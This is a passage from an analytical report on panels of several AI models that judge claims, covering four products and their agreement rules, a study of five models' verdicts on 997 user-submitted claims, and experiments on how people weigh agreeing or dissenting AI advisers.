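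Estimates from one game helped predict choices in the other two, which suggests that the estimates captured something stable. But preferences measured with 15 standard economics tests didn't consistently predict how the models played. A model's questionnaire answers can be a poor guide to what it does, just as its stated probabilities can fail to match its decisions. This is a reason to estimate a panel judge's reliability from its verdicts on the kind of claim it will assess, allowing for some random errors.

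Abels and colleagues also gave the models their priorities, through 24 descriptions of characters who cared to different degrees about money, fairness or the environment. The estimated preferences broadly followed these descriptions. Preferences may therefore have carried over from game to game because the description stayed in the prompt, and a model without one might be less consistent.

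## Panels in use: what products report and how often models disagree

The panels that companies and programmers have released since late 2025 use much simpler methods than the ones researchers test. Of four prominent examples, three have a language model compare or merge the answers, and only one counts how many models made the same point.

### Four products and their rules

Perplexity, an AI search company, launched Model Council on February 5, 2026. Model Council sends a question to three models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 (Shapiro, 2026, *Perplexity Launches “Model Council” to Cross-Validate AI Answers Across Top Models*). A synthesizer model then reads their answers, resolves differences where it can, and writes a single answer that shows where the models agree and differ.

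On March 30, 2026, Microsoft announced a similar feature called Council for Researcher, the Copilot tool that writes research reports. As gauravanand (2026) explains in *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI each write a full report, and a judge model summarizes where the two agree, where they diverge and what each adds. The announcement includes test results for a companion feature, in which one model reviews another's draft, but not for Council. According to Microsoft's help page, users get both full reports along with the summary, so they can check one against the other.

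Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote llm-council as a weekend project to help him read books. VentureBeat's *A weekend vibe code hack by Andrej Karpathy quietly sketches the missing* reports that, by default, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 answer a question and then evaluate one another's answers without knowing which model wrote them. Gemini 3, acting as "chairman", reads the answers and rankings and writes the final answer. When Karpathy used it on book chapters, the models consistently praised GPT-5.1 most and Claude least. Karpathy found GPT-5.1 too wordy and preferred Gemini, so the models' agreement did not predict his preference.

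Among the products covered here, only Star Chamber, a code review tool, counts how many models raise each problem. According to the Mozilla.ai blog post *The Star Chamber* (2026), each model lists the problems it finds in a fixed format, with a location, category and severity. The tool groups problems by location and category, then labels each one "consensus" if every model raised it, "majority" if two or more did, and "individual" if only one did.

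| | Models that answer | What compares the answers | Numerical threshold | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's Model Council | Three, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini | A synthesizer model | None given | One answer that shows agreement and differences |
| Microsoft's Council | One from Anthropic, one from OpenAI | A judge model | None given | Both reports and a summary |
| llm-council | Four by default | The four models, then a chairman | None given | A final answer from the chairman |
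| Star Chamber | Three by default | A matching rule | Two models in the sample settings | Problems sorted by how many models raised them |

Star Chamber's threshold is a number of models, not a share of the panel, so a problem that two of five models raised would still be a "majority" issue by the post's definition.

### Deciding what counts as the same claim

Counting agreement requires first deciding which statements make the same claim. Suppose one model reports that grapefruit juice raises a drug's level by 20 percent, and another reports that the juice has no important effect on patients. Both could be right, so a summary could state that the models agree the interaction is mild, or that they disagree about whether the drug interacts with grapefruit juice at all. In the products from Perplexity and Microsoft, a single model makes that choice without a vote or threshold, so even with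 a panel of three, the step that matters most to the user can depend on one model's reading.

In llm-council's default setup, the chairman belongs to the same model family as one of the members. If the chairman shares that member's mistakes, it may keep them in the final answer even when the other three members disagree.

Star Chamber's matching rule is easier to inspect, but it can also give wrong results about agreement. Two models that find different mistakes on the same line would appear to agree if each filed its mistake under "correctness". If they found the same mistake but filed it under different categories, it would appear as two individual observations.

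A model that doesn't mention a fault may have considered it and found nothing wrong, or may have missed it. If only one of three models mentions a fault, the other two haven't necessarily voted against it. The editors could get a vote from every model by extracting each claim from the reports and asking all three for a verdict on it. This would take more calls, but it would also let the editors choose the wording themselves.

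In an early test, Star Chamber reviewed its own code using GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. All three models raised the same three problems, and two of the three raised another two. The post describes all five as legitimate and says that problems raised by every model are "almost always worth fixing". It also says that the most valuable comment sometimes comes from a single model. These are a developer's impressions, without a count of false alarms or missed faults. The tool only gives advice, so a developer decides what to do with each comment.

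Some questions put to panels have no correct answer. Shapiro lists career moves and gift ideas among the suggested uses of Model Council. Sasahara and colleagues argue that merging verdicts suits questions with a correct answer, such as whether two drugs interact. Merging verdicts can hide legitimate disagreement on a question of fairness. They think AI systems alone shouldn't decide whether a question has a correct answer.

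### Five models and 997 claims

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova, 2026), a study from the fact-checking platform Lenz, measured how often leading models agree on claims that people actually want checked. It used 1,000 claims that Lenz users had submitted in May 2026 or later, in a neutral wording produced by the platform. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research and Grok 4.5, all with web search, each judged every claim once. Each model had to choose "True", "Mostly True", "Mixed", "Mostly False" or "False", without the option to abstain, and rate its confidence from 1 to 10.

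Fable 5 gave no usable answer on 145 claims, so the researchers tried an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, on those. After this step, 997 claims had five verdicts each, and about 14 percent of the verdicts listed under Fable 5 came from Opus 4.8.

| Largest group of models with the same verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 365 | 37% |
| Four | 246 | 25% |
| Three | 274 | 27% |
| Two or fewer | 112 | 11% |

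A panel that required unanimity would have given a verdict on 37 percent of these claims. Requiring four votes would have raised coverage to 61 percent, and requiring three would have raised it to 89 percent.

On 400 claims, the models disagreed by only one step, such as between "True" and "Mostly True". They disagreed by at least two steps on 232 claims, or 23 percent, and 34 claims received both "True" and "False". One of the 34 was "Slavery is illegal in every country in the world", which two models rated "False", two "Mostly True" and one "True". The verdict may depend on whether "illegal" means that no law permits slavery or that every country punishes it as a crime.

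The models also seem to use the labels differently. Sonar rated 32 percent of claims "True" and Gemini 60 percent. But the share rated either "True" or "Mostly True" varied much less, from 60 percent for Sonar to 73 percent for Grok. A product that reported only whether a claim was broadly true would probably show far more agreement from the same models. When at least three models chose "True" or "False", the panel was unanimous about half the time, compared with only 5 percent of the time when at least three chose "Mostly True".

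Models disagreed most often on health claims, with verdicts at least two steps apart on 30 percent of 181 claims, compared with 13 percent of 164 history claims. The samples are small, but the medical editors will probably have to leave more claims unsettled than an editor of a history reference would.

### High confidence on most answers

The models gave a confidence of 9 or 10 on 76 percent of their answers, so a high rating from one model reveals little. Gemini chose 10 on 69 percent of claims, while Claude chose it on 18 percent. Jordanov and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.77 for verdicts and only 0.44 for confidence. Krippendorff recommends relying on such ratings only when alpha is at least 0.80.

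The lowest of the five ratings was more informative.

| Lowest confidence on the panel | Claims | Any disagreement | Verdicts two or more steps apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 149 | 86% | 54% |
| 9 or 10 | 451 | 36% | 3% |
| 10 | 126 | 9% | 0% |

Low confidence ratings still need checking. Gemini gave 24 claims its lowest confidence rating, 1, but judged every one of them plain "True" or "False". Judging from the figures, the models disagreed about these claims less often than average. Gemini may have read the scale backwards, in which case a 1 that looks like a warning would mean it was very confident.

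### What disagreement reveals without known answers

Nobody had established the correct verdicts, so the study can only give a minimum error rate. Jordanov and colleagues point out that if exactly one of the five labels is right for each claim, at least one model erred on 63 percent of claims. By the same reasoning, at least 23 percent of all verdicts were wrong.

That figure counts "Mostly True" as an error whenever "True" is the best label, which is harsh. A more lenient test counts only substantial errors, meaning verdicts at least two steps from the best label. On 109 claims, or 11 percent, two verdicts were three or four steps apart, so at least one of them must have been a substantial error.

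Neither calculation puts an upper limit on the number of errors, because all 365 unanimous verdicts could in principle be wrong. The rate of unanimity doesn't indicate how many are wrong either. Panels were unanimous about equally often on Kohli's sentence pairs and on the medical questions in MedXpertQA, but 9 percent of the unanimous answers were wrong on the sentence pairs and 79 percent on the medical questions.

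Labelled tests can measure such error rates, but their questions may be old enough that the models saw the answers in training, and may not resemble what users ask. The Lenz claims are recent and come from real users, so they give a better estimate of coverage. The editors could estimate both error rates and coverage by collecting claims from their own readers and having experts check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts.

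The study has other limits. All the claims came from one platform, whose users often submit several about the same news event. Jordanov is the chief executive of Lenz, which benefits if people conclude that one model isn't enough, although the researchers published their data and code. In 39 of the 5,000 runs, a model's sources included Lenz's site, despite efforts to exclude it, and in 10 of those the source was the platform's verdict on the same claim.

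Each model judged each claim only once, so some of the disagreement between models may occur because a model's verdict on the same claim can vary from run to run. If all five models usually gave the same verdict on a claim, but each independently departed from it 5 percent of the time, at least one would depart from it on 23 percent of claims.

### How people respond to agreement and dissent

Even an accurate count can mislead people if they give it the wrong weight. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested this in *More Isn't Always Better* with 348 participants, who each made 50 predictions. Depending on the group, they predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They made an initial choice, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers with written explanations, and made a final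 choice.

The advisers were simple decision trees, not language models, though GPT-4o wrote their explanations. Each was right on 35 of the 50 cases. Participants began at about 64 percent accuracy. On the income task, those with three advisers finished at 73.7 percent and those with one at 70.6 percent. Three advisers also helped on the dating task, but not clearly on the reoffending task. Five were not significantly better than one on any task.

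The next table shows how often participants who initially disagreed with the advice switched to the adviser's answer, or to the majority's answer when there were five advisers.

| Task | One adviser | Five to zero | Four to one | Three to two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54% | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 33% | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 43% | 65% | 42% | 28% |

By the margin formula, a three-to-two vote is as strong as one adviser's answer, but participants followed it much less often. On two of the tasks, they followed a four-to-one vote about as often as a single adviser, although it is much stronger evidence by the formula. Their caution may have been justified, because the trees came from the same training data and close votes probably arose on harder cases, where the majority was less reliable.

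Dissent among the advisers helped participants keep right answers but made them less likely to correct wrong ones. With three advisers, participants who started with the right answer on income while the majority was wrong kept it 60 percent of the time when one adviser dissented, but only 21 percent of the time when the advisers were unanimous. When the majority was right and the participant was wrong, a dissenting adviser reduced the rate of switching to the right answer from 90 to 46 percent. Giving the advisers human names, faces and a conversational tone made no significant difference to accuracy.

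Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, found a similar tradeoff when people saw a second opinion. In three experiments with 1,280 participants in total, people judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI model that was right on 15. Some also saw a second opinion on every review, and they followed the AI's wrong advice less often but also rejected more of its right advice. Accuracy didn't improve in either of the experiments that always showed the second opinion, and in one it fell for two of the four groups that saw it.

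The quality of the second opinions explains part of this. One set came from people who agreed with the AI on only 30 percent of the reviews. Since the AI was wrong on five reviews, those people could have been right on at most 55 percent, so participants were reacting to many mistaken objections. Attributing the second opinion to a person rather than to another AI made no significant difference.

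In the third experiment, participants could ask for a second opinion. Those who asked relied less on the AI's wrong advice and did not clearly reject more of its correct advice, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. A product could show minority answers when users click to see them, although users who never click would miss any important dissent.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants saw the separate outputs that an AI system produced from different kinds of input. Agreement between the outputs made them more likely to follow the advice, even though it gave no indication of whether the advice was right. The study couldn't establish why. Agreement among panel members that share most of their errors is nearly as uninformative.

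The way models reach agreement may also affect how users respond. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) compared a majority of AI agents with a condition in which agreement spread gradually. On factual questions, the majority changed people's opinions faster and further, while gradual agreement could inflate their confidence. The effects were smaller and less consistent on questions of value. Star Chamber has an optional debate mode in which models see an anonymous summary of one another's comments and can change their positions. Users who watch the models converge may become more confident even when the models are only copying one another.

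Sasahara and colleagues propose comparing three displays. The first shows only the individual verdicts, the second adds the vote margin and an estimated confidence, and the third gives a single reconciled answer with an estimated confidence and access to the full panel. Each display would explain how much disagreement to expect from good advisers. They suggest measuring whether users judge correctly, whether their reliance fits the strength of the vote, and how much effort they need to reconcile the answers.
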